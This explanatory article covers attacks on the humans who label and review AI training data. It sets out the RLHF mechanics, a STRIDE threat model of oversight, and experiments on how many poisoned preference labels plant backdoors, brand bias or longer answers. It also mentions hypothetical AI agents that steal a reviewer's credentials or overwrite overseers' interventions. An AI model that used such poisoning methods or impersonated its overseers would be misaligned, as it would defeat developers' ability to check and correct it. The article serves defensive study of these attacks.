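# Attacks on the humans who label, review and oversee AI training

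## Where human judgment enters AI training

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely partly on human judgment to train and check their models. Raters, also called annotators, label data or compare a model's answers. Safety reviewers examine a model's behaviour, its flagged outputs or a training decision for danger, and can stop or escalate what they find. An attacker who influences either group may be able to change what a model learns, or get a dangerous model past its checks, without touching the developer's code. Even without an outside attacker, a model's own outputs sometimes lead honest people to the wrong judgment.

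Human judgment shapes model behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the answers people would probably prefer.

### From a rater's screen to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful material. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes afterwards, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps: people rank the model's outputs, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same item, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model to score outputs, and the developer uses those scores to train the first model further.

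To produce a single label, a rater might read a user's question about whether two common painkillers are safe together, compare two answers, A and B, and mark A as better. Ideally, both answers come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, that models differ in how they write, so judgments about a model's own answers improve it more than judgments about another model's. Some interfaces offer eight grades of preference, but developers commonly reduce the grade to "A" or "B" before training. The label adds one preference pair to the dataset, consisting of the prompt, the two answers and a mark on the chosen one. The pair doesn't include the rater's reason or establish that A is correct, because both answers can be wrong and the rater may have picked the less bad one.

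Many such pairs train the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for any answer. Developers mostly fit it with a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, or scores, of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding ten to every score does not change it. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

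Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer already scores higher and large when it scores lower. A false label on an easy comparison therefore moves the scores more than a true one does. This matters for label poisoning, the use of deliberately wrong or slanted labels to change what a model learns. Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B. A label for A widens the gap with a force of only 0.12 (1 − 0.88), while a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.88, about seven times as strong. True labels keep A ahead because there are more of them.

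The last step is optimization. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. This penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores, and a larger β makes it stricter. No person reads most of the answers at this stage, so any slant in the labels reaches prompts that no rater saw. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labeled pairs themselves, and it depends just as heavily on the labels.

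### The people and what they can reach

Most raters work through a data vendor rather than for the company whose model they shape. The vendor recruits them as crowd workers or contractors, manages them, and sells the results to the developer. Lambert says a small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with labels delivered weekly and many of the early ones thrown away. The start-up Mercor, one of the large vendors, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

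A pseudonymous writer called Katya describes doing this work in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI. A LinkedIn advertisement from one company sent her to the page of another, Mercor, which asked her to switch on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin. She took it for a scam and closed the tab. Weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined a chat channel with several hundred others, where managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and other workers reviewed her finished tasks. That project ended within days. The next offer came with an onboarding call 45 minutes after signing, on a Sunday evening. When genuine recruitment looks this much like fraud, contractors have very little to help them tell the two apart.

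Raters normally have access to prompts, instructions and outputs, some perhaps from an unreleased model, but not to the model's code or weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). A vendor's project managers have wider influence because they can issue instructions to everyone on a project.

Paid experts are a growing part of this workforce. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that labs pay civil rights attorneys that rate. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid trainers as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs and recent holders of advanced degrees. These trainers often write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a given prompt, instead of choosing between two answers. A rubric can affect more of the training than a single comparison, because the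 developer can grade any number of answers against it.

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so the developer can fix the fault. They may be crowd workers, outside specialists or staff. Their access is sensitive in a different way, since they know which attacks still work.

Safety reviewers are typically the developer's employees, though some are vendor staff or outside evaluators. Depending on their job, they see flagged conversations, test results and incident reports, and a few have a say in whether a training run continues or a model ships. Their work can overlap with that of raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that workers may rotate between safety labelling and preference ranking at the same vendor.

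Users of chat applications, whom nobody employs or vets, also judge answers, either by giving a thumbs up or down or by choosing the better of two. Lambert says that some applications use this feedback to train future models and others only to compare current ones. The feedback may be hard to replace, since *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things AI judges miss. Some people become raters without knowing it. Collecting fresh labels is expensive, so many teams use public datasets. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes one whose 349,000 training pairs come from votes on Reddit, which anyone with an account could have cast.

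### How far AI feedback has replaced human labels

An AI model can also compare answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early and influential version of this method, a model replaces the human rater and picks the answer that better fits a written set of principles. AI labels are much cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of $1.30 for a human-labelled pair and one to two cents for a pair that AI models both wrote and judged.

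They then trained three small open models on the data each budget could buy. AI-labelled data delivered most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human-labelled data overtook it only on general helpfulness, for two of the three models, at $13,000. On summarization it never caught up. An AI judge scored the results, which may have slightly favoured the AI labels, and models this small are far from the frontier. Still, a small team with no special needs has little financial reason to hire human raters.

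The leading laboratories do not publish their mix, so their practice is less clear. According to Lambert, AI now largely writes the example answers, and in mathematics and code an automatic check of correctness can often replace a preference label. He says the laboratories still use human preference labels and treat them as a competitive advantage. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as less noisy but more biased. A statistical survey with the same title as his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), agrees that AI feedback can match human labels on summarization and dialogue, but warns that an AI judge's bias or overconfidence passes into the training objective.

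Pipelines that mix human and AI labels probably concentrate the risk. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, used carefully collected human labels to guide large-scale AI annotation. In such a design, fewer people make judgments and each judgment has more influence, so a corrupted human label or rubric could spread errors through the AI labels that depend on it.

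### Four routes of attack

Someone who wants a model to favour a certain company, or a safety reviewer to approve something without proper scrutiny, can try to do so in four ways.

Attackers can deceive honest raters and reviewers, for example with a forged message from a project manager that changes the labelling instructions, or a fake login page that collects a password.

Attackers can corrupt workers, who knowingly give false judgments for money, under threat, out of conviction, or because an outside organisation placed them in the job for that purpose.

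Attackers can impersonate people. The labels arrive under an approved rater's name, but another person or a program produced them. Deception often comes first. For example, an attacker gets the rater's password through a phishing message, and the impersonation begins when the attacker logs in with it.

Attackers can also mislead raters through the outputs they judge. Even when the rater is honest, the account is secure and the instructions are genuine, these outputs can lead to labels that train the wrong behaviour. Hahm and colleagues built a model whose better answers also carried a bias, such as praise for a brand. Raters chose those answers for their quality. Because the labels didn't record the raters' reasons and the model itself had generated the pairs, the reward model learned to favour the bias along with the quality, and training strengthened both. The researchers planted this link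 between quality and bias deliberately, but a model could also acquire one by accident.

An outsider can use this last route too. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, describes a hypothetical attacker who only submits pairs of pictures for others to rate. The preferred picture looks good to a person, but its features inside the reward model resemble those of a different concept that the attacker wants to promote. Raters poison the dataset even when they answer correctly, so gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that a developer hides among ordinary ones to test raters, would not reveal the attack. The paper assumes that an attacker could get into the supply of pairs and does not claim to have verified this.

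These distinctions affect which defenses work. For example, a phishing-resistant login helps against a stolen password but not against a bribed rater who signs in with her own account.

### Honest error and honest disagreement

Many odd labels come from people who haven't been attacked. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that when two of its authors independently judged the same 50 comparisons for each task, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarization, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The paper cites a figure of 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness data from 2022.

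Part of this is plain error. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Working conditions also contribute. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the job's problems.

Another part is real difference of opinion. Coyne argues that whether this counts as error depends on the raters' role. If their task is to extend the developer's judgment to new cases, a rater who departs from it has made a mistake. If they supply evidence of what a community thinks, or have some authority to decide as its representatives, their disagreement is part of what the developer set out to collect. A defender who removes every unusual rater may therefore remove an honest minority. There is also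 no neutral preference to recover from the ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons yield a single score that reflects, among other things, how the developer sampled and combined the raters.

Honest mistakes probably scatter mostly at random, while attacks mostly push labels in one direction. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the effect. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no measurement of the shift. If they are right, a one-sided drift in the labels is a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack. Telling strain from an attack would require knowing who produced each label and under what conditions, and the datasets open to outside analysis do not reliably include even the raters' identifiers.

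### A hypothetical pipeline

The calculations in later sections all use one invented developer with 50 safety reviewers and 500 raters, who each make 200 comparisons. Each comparison goes to only one rater unless otherwise stated.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Comparisons in total | 100,000 |
| One rater's share of the labels | 0.2% |
| Raters whose entire work makes up 1% of the labels | 5 |
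| Labour cost at $1.30 per comparison | $130,000 |
| Labour cost of one rater's 200 comparisons | $260 |
| Cost of the same number of AI-labelled pairs | about $1,000 to $2,000 |

Such a dataset contains a lot of noise even when every rater is honest. Suppose that each comparison has one answer that most careful raters would choose, and that raters miss it independently and equally often. If two raters agree 63% of the time, each picks the expected answer about 75.5% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63), so around 24,500 of the 100,000 labels would go against the expected answer with no attacker present. Five corrupt raters who falsified all their labels would contribute 1,000, which is easy to overlook among so many. Those 1,000 labels would still be 1% of the dataset, and preference-poisoning experiments such as *Best-of-Venom* use shares of just 1 to 5%.

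The calculation is different for the 50 reviewers because nobody averages their decisions. If cases are split evenly among them and one signature is enough to clear a case, a single compromised reviewer controls 2% of all cases, ten times the share of labels that a single rater controls. An attacker who can choose which reviewer receives a particular case needs to compromise only that reviewer.

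## Mapping how a labelling or review process could be attacked

A developer with 500 raters and 50 reviewers cannot guard every person and message equally well, so it needs to know which attacks would be easy and which would do the most harm. Security engineers work this out with a threat model, a structured list of what they must protect, from whom, and the possible routes of attack. Microsoft used to teach threat modelling by asking staff to brainstorm, and found that the exercise worked much better with some structure.

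The usual method is to draw how information moves, mark where it reaches someone with more authority, list the entry points and the things worth protecting, list the threats, choose countermeasures, and check for gaps. The last step in OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a guide from a software security non-profit, is to ask whether the result is good enough for the system at hand.

In 2025 a team from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and several universities applied this method to human oversight of AI. They argued that earlier researchers had mostly studied whether overseers are effective, and had overlooked that overseers are also a new target for attackers. The team modelled the oversight process as if it were software. Their model covers AI systems already in use, and its worked example is a retinal scanner in an eye clinic. It doesn't cover raters, but most of the method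 applies to them too.

### Drawing the pipeline

The German team's diagram has six parts: the users, the AI system, the overseers, the overseers' IT system, their superiors and an external advisory board. A labelling pipeline needs a different diagram. In the previous section's hypothetical pipeline, pairs of answers go from the model to a labelling platform, and the raters' labels go through the vendor's quality checks into the developer's dataset and then to the training software. Instructions go from the developer's researchers through the vendor's project managers to the raters. Safety reviewers are on a separate branch, where test results and flagged outputs go to a review tool and a decision goes back to the training team.

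The next step is to mark where privileges change. The German team distinguishes five levels: advisers, users, the AI, overseers and superiors. Crossings between levels deserve attention because that is where something from a less trusted party influences a more trusted one. For example, a contractor's click becomes training data, or text the model wrote appears on the screen of the person judging it.

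The German team lists three entry points, which are the users' login, the overseers' login and the access that superiors have. The last is easy to forget, because a manager can change what overseers do simply by telling them to. A labelling pipeline adds the channel for instructions, the supply of prompts and answers, the vendor's data deliveries and the training software. Information can also leak through exit points, such as a rater's screen that shows answers from an unreleased model.

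### What there is to protect

Some assets are familiar from any computer system: login credentials, personal data, and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system as a whole. To these the German team adds four conditions for effective oversight, which they take from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*:

- Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference. A safety reviewer has it if her "stop" really stops the training run. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
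- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software, and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, may have the other three conditions in full.

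Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and good intentions, each to a sufficient degree. On their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible. They reach this definition by argument, from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and they say it will take considerable empirical research to work out which workplace factors support which condition. They think the definition also fits many other roles in AI development, which would include raters.

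The conditions help a defender because attacks that look alike from outside can damage different conditions. Bribery damages a reviewer's intentions, while coercion damages her self-control. A coerced reviewer probably still wants to do her job, and may report the threat if she has a safe way to do so. A bribed reviewer has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the developer needs a check that works without his cooperation. Better tools won't fix his motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of how to design overseers' work and interfaces, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions, although satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

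### Six kinds of threat

The German team lists the threats using STRIDE, a scheme that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

Spoofing means acting under a false identity, for example by submitting labels through a rater's stolen account. The German team counts this as damage to self-control, because the victim no longer controls what her account does. They also describe an AI agent that finds a reviewer's credentials through badly secured tools and uses them to impersonate the reviewer, which would bypass human oversight completely.

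Tampering means altering data or software. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) tampered with the training software. A user who wants a less hateful model gives honestly labelled preference pairs to a rigged tool. A small classifier inside the tool picks out the pairs that involve hate speech, and the tool swaps the chosen and rejected answers before it trains the reward model. When it swapped all of those pairs, the accuracy of one reward model fell from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of another from 66.7% to 63.4%. Swapping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by about two points and one point, respectively. The reward models were small and old, but a developer who watched only overall accuracy could mistake a drop of a point or two for noise, even though the tool had reversed labels on the topic the user cared about. In the German team's terms, the people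 overseeing the model mainly lose epistemic access, because they no longer understand what it has learned.

Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove it. A vendor's project manager could tell raters in a chat to favour a certain brand, then delete the message. The German team also counts bribery and coercion as repudiation, reasoning that a corrupted overseer who can edit the logs can hide what he did. But a bribed reviewer may not need to edit the logs, because he can approve a dangerous model under his own name and call it an honest mistake.

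Information disclosure covers leaks, such as a rater photographing answers from an unreleased model. A leak can also enable other attacks. A rater who learns which tasks are gold questions can answer those correctly and falsify the rest, so leaking a short list of them could disable a check on the whole dataset.

Denial of service makes a system unavailable to the people who need it. The German team mainly has in mind floods of network traffic, which could cut off people who oversee the AI remotely and so remove their causal power. An attacker could also flood reviewers with hundreds of harmless but suspicious-looking outputs, so that the harmful one waits in the queue or gets only a few seconds of attention. Sterz and colleagues point out that severe time pressure can damage both epistemic access and causal power.

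Elevation of privilege means gaining rights one should not have. For example, a rater on a badly configured platform might be able to edit other people's labels. The German team worries that an AI in a deployed system could gain rights similar to its overseers' and overwrite their interventions, which would again take away the overseers' causal power.

These categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* gives the example of an attacker who elevates his privileges and then tampers with data. Overlap does little harm while a team is collecting threats, but it matters when they pick countermeasures, because each category has its own standard remedies. Better logging is an obvious remedy for repudiation. If a team files bribery only under repudiation, it may be able to establish later who approved the dangerous model, but it will not have prevented the approval.

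### When the target is training data

The German team mentions poisoned training data as a supply-chain problem that gives overseers a false picture of their system. In a labelling pipeline, the data is the main target, which changes much of the map.

One change is that a false label has no effect until training, perhaps weeks later, whereas the overseer of a running system can override a bad output on the spot. Locking the attacker out doesn't remove the false label. The stored labels are therefore a separate asset to protect, and so is a reliable record of who produced each one.

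The German team wants to protect overseers' causal power over the AI, and the same goal makes sense for safety reviewers, but a developer should try to keep each rater's causal power small. Project managers may produce no labels and still influence all of them, so their accounts need much stronger protection than their label count would suggest.

One advantage of labelling is that the developer can check the work before using it. Two people can judge the same pair, or an analyst can compare one rater's choices with everyone else's. A reviewer's approval, by contrast, may take effect at once.

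Finally, STRIDE has no obvious place for genuine, unaltered outputs that mislead an honest rater. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in deployed systems, where an attacker influences an AI's output to change what its operator notices, trusts or ignores. How reliable a human check is then depends on things like workload, time pressure and whether the operator has independent evidence. A team that works only through STRIDE's six categories could miss this attack route, so the team should add it to the list.

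### Ranking the threats

A developer needs more than a list of threats to decide where to spend money. The German team recommends estimating how easy each attack is and how much damage it could do, but leaves this to whoever applies the method. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much of this estimation for technical attacks on machine-learning systems. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire with one attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. The software turns the answers into scores for feasibility and impact, adds success rates from published experiments, and produces a ranked list. The researchers tried it on six applications and report that its results agreed closely with expert analysis, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a record of real attacks would be.

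A small team can do a rough version by hand. The scores below, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), are illustrative guesses about the hypothetical pipeline. Priority is ease multiplied by damage.

| Asset | Attacker | Route | Ease | Damage | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a risky model | Outsider | Phishes a reviewer's password | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Instructions to all 500 raters | Outsider posing as a project manager | Sends a forged message | 3 | 4 | 12 |
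| Approval of a risky model | Bribed reviewer | Signs knowingly | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 labels | Five bribed raters | Submit false labels | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Stored preference pairs | Supplier of training software | Swaps labels on one topic | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 200 labels | Outsider | Phishes one rater's password | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The easiest attack in the table, phishing one rater's password, has the lowest priority because it would give the attacker control of only 0.2% of the labels. With 500 raters to try, an outsider can probably find one who falls for it. Bribing five raters might be cheap, since matching their pay for the whole job would cost $1,300. Whether their 1,000 labels should score 3 for damage depends on how many false labels it takes to change a model.

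Given these scores, the developer should start with the reviewers' approvals. It could give all 50 reviewers a phishing-resistant login and require a second signature before anyone trains or releases a risky model. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of compromising any given reviewer, and the two signatures were independent, the chance of compromising both would be one in a hundred. The real gain would be smaller, because one message might fool both people, or the second might sign only because the first did. If the changes still cut the ease of both attacks on reviewers to 1, their priority would fall to 5 and the forged instruction would move to the top of the table. The next step might be a rule that raters follow only instructions posted inside the platform and confirmed by two managers.

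This arithmetic is crude, because a score of 4 does not mean twice as much as a 2, and a one-point change can move a row a long way. If bribing a reviewer scored 3 for ease instead of 2, its total would rise from 10 to 15. The wide gap between the scores for a reviewer's account and a rater's account is probably meaningful, but the order of the middle rows isn't.

### Checking the countermeasures

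The German team proposes six countermeasures: intrusion detection, encryption, network management to handle floods of traffic, transparency about a system's components and training data, staff training, and red-teaming. They call this a minimal set and leave the question of its effectiveness to future research.

The six measures leave obvious gaps when compared with the table. Encryption doesn't stop a bribed reviewer who logs in normally, and intrusion detection may not notice him. Against bribery and coercion, the team relies mostly on training, supported by conflict-of-interest rules and secure channels for reporting threats. Training is also one of their main defences against phishing, though field trials have cast doubt on how well it works for that. The six include neither phishing-resistant logins nor a second signature. The team comes closer to addressing these gaps in the clinic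 example, where they recommend spreading oversight across several parties because a doctor who relied on the scanner's wrong diagnosis may not want to expose the error. An AI developer would have the same problem with a safety reviewer whose bonus depended on the launch date.

A defender can look for such gaps by taking the four routes from the previous section (deceiving people, corrupting them, impersonating them and misleading them through model outputs) and asking what would stop each one if the person involved noticed nothing or didn't want to help. If the only safeguard is that someone will be careful, the process has a gap there.

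Even a complete map shows only that a countermeasure exists, not whether it works. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* argues that human checks should be tested as security controls, "not assumed to be sufficient", and that methods for doing this still need research. A developer could already run some simple tests, such as sending raters a harmless forged instruction and counting how many follow it, or planting 100 false labels and counting how many its quality checks catch. If the checks caught 30, the developer could expect about 700 of the five bribed raters' 1,000 labels to get through, provided the planted labels resembled theirs.

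### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it automatically, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

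These duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 does not require anyone to protect overseers from bribery, threats or phishing. Sterz and colleagues compared an earlier version with their four conditions. They found that it reflected epistemic access, causal power and self-control but included little about fitting intentions, because the law regulates actions and not motives. They note that the Act's large penalties still give people a strong incentive to comply.

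The European Commission's *Article 15*, on cybersecurity, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities, and to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. An outsider with a stolen password seems to count as an unauthorised third party. A bribed rater probably doesn't, because she has authorised access, although the measures against data poisoning might still cover her labels.

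The hypothetical developer's raters would most likely fall outside Article 14. They work before the system is in use, and the high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit, but not comparing chatbot answers. A company that built a recruitment tool on the developer's model would have duties under both articles. It is still unclear how detailed those duties will be, because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, they had published one standard by October 2026, on quality management.

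## How many corrupted labels it takes to change a model

In one attack in the previous section's threat table, five bribed raters falsify all their work, which corrupts 1,000 labels, or 1% of the data. The table's damage score for this attack, 3 out of 5, was a guess. Since 2023, several research teams have measured the damage by altering part of a preference dataset, training a model on it, and comparing the result with a model trained on clean data. They report that the share of labels they had to corrupt ranged from 0.3%, for one very narrow goal, to a quarter or more, for making a model generally worse.

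### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret word. In their scenario, a rater wants anyone who knows the word to get harmful answers from a model that otherwise refuses. They altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and trained versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, on it, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights).

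The reward model was easy to corrupt. Altering 212 conversations, 0.5% of the total, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 73% to about 43% when the trigger was present, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. It didn't reliably learn the backdoor until the altered share reached 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations. Rando and Tramèr think altering that many might be impractical for an attacker. One obstacle is that the reward model, not the raters, does the scoring in the last stage of training. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among honest raters.

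Some attacks need no trigger. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer answers, which would cost customers more because many AI companies charge by length. They flipped 5% of the labels in a publicly available safety dataset. The model's answers grew longer on 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). The share of harmful answers also rose as a side effect, from 7.4% to 9.9%. When they flipped the same number of labels less selectively, only 57% of answers grew longer and 13.7% were harmful. The extra harmful answers might make a less selective attack easier for the developer to notice.

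Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. They added 3,500 pairs to the Reddit dataset described earlier (1% of its size) or 2,000 pairs to an Anthropic dataset (4.6%). The attack worked for 18 of the 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset, and praise was easier to plant than criticism. On the Anthropic data, planting praise worked for each of the six names. The model praised the chosen name in at least 95% of its answers, even where it was irrelevant, so any user would notice. But the reward model's accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checked only that number would have seen nothing wrong.

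This attack was harder than the 1% figure suggests. The planted answers also made up about 5% of the examples that the language model imitated before RLHF began. When the researchers had a clean reward model rank the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely chose the planted ones unless they were already in the majority. The researchers suggest getting the two kinds of training data from separate sources.

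### A formula for the effect

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 21 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one test they altered 3% of the data so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. The average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point in one model to 82 points in another. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family the effect grew from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the largest, but in the Yi 1.5 family the model with 9 billion parameters was slightly more resistant than the one with 6 billion.

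In another test, they flipped 5% of the labels in a different dataset to make the answers worse whenever the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell by between 21% and 58%, depending on the model, but honesty fell by at most 12%.

Fu and colleagues also varied the altered share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla and the model Llama 3 8B, they fitted this formula:

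log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Here r is the altered share of the data and f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla. Taking the logarithm as natural, which roughly matches what they measured at 3%, the formula gives these rates:

| Share of data altered | Answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Each extra percentage point multiplies the rate by about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of poisoned data can change behaviour dramatically. The effect looks milder for this target, since by the formula the model would mention Tesla in only one answer in 400 at 1%. But a developer who sees almost no effect at 1% cannot assume that 5% is safe. The formula describes only the tested range. Just above 5% it would give a rate of more than 100%, and the same kind of formula fitted mentions of Trump in this model less well.

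### What 2025 and 2026 added

Newer experiments show that a well-informed attacker needs fewer labels. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, using three 7-billion-parameter models and the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr. In attacks with a trigger, corrupting a carefully selected 0.5% of the comparisons made Llama 2 about as harmful as corrupting 4% at random, according to ratings by GPT-4. By a second measure of harm, the selective attack was somewhat less effective.

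That attacker had advantages a rater would lack, including the whole dataset and a copy of the model already trained on it. The most useful comparisons also differed between models. The selections for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two, so an attacker couldn't simply choose comparisons using one model and use them against another.

The attack was far harder without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that altering a selected 25% of the data had about the same effect as altering a random 50%.

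In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2026), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues tested how many flips an attacker could leave out and still steer the model in the same direction. They started from the 5% attack that lengthens answers. They could drop 8% to 13% of the flips on a dataset of 74,000 comparisons, depending on the model, and 20% to 30% on one of 161,000. On a dataset of 3,820 they could drop none. Larger datasets contain more redundancy, so more combinations of flips produce the same reward model and the attacker can use the smallest. With fewer flips, the attack was weaker on the largest dataset, where one model's answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. The theory behind the method also assumes that the attacker knows how the victim's reward model works.

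This does not make large datasets easier to attack overall. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number of new pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset. Doubling the honest data would therefore roughly double the number of pairs the attacker needs. Kusaka and colleagues' savings of at most 30% are small by comparison.

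Duan and colleagues tested an attack called BadReward on image generators. They poisoned 2% of a dataset of 44,900 preference pairs and tried six goals, such as making a model draw chief executives as bald. In one model the share of bald executives rose from 9% to 92%, and the highest rate for any goal was 97%. On ordinary prompts, scores for image appeal and for matching the prompt changed by less than 1%. Six statistical detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of clean pairs, each caught fewer than 7% of the poisoned ones.

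In BadReward, the attack described earlier, honest raters poison the dataset. In a small blind test, annotators gave the label the attacker wanted on 92% of 120 pairs.

One of the six goals, cats in a flat anime style, failed on one of the two image generators. That generator almost never draws such cats, and training can reinforce only what a model sometimes produces. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran into a similar limit. They estimate that corrupting only the reward model would probably work if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. Attackers may therefore find it easier to make an existing behavior more common than to introduce a new one, although direct preference optimization partly avoids this limit because it trains on the supplied answers.

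Training methods can reduce the effect, but so far not by much. Fu and colleagues found that a variant of direct preference optimization designed for noisy labels reduced the average drop in answer quality under attack only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. The best of the five methods they compared reduced it to 22.7. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes methods meant to withstand both deliberate flips and random noise, up to a fixed number of labels.

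### Why a narrow target may need fewer labels

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest figure. The researchers tried to promote a single answer by flipping 0.3% of the labels in a dataset of 30,000 pairs, or about 90 labels. The reward model then ranked that answer above the alternatives every time, although it had previously been the lowest-scoring answer in the dataset. After full training on data with 1% of the labels flipped, the language model gave a randomly chosen target answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%. The defences they tried made little difference. They ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost, and they think the dataset was unusually vulnerable because it reuses a limited set of prompts and answers and so contains many near-copies of the target.

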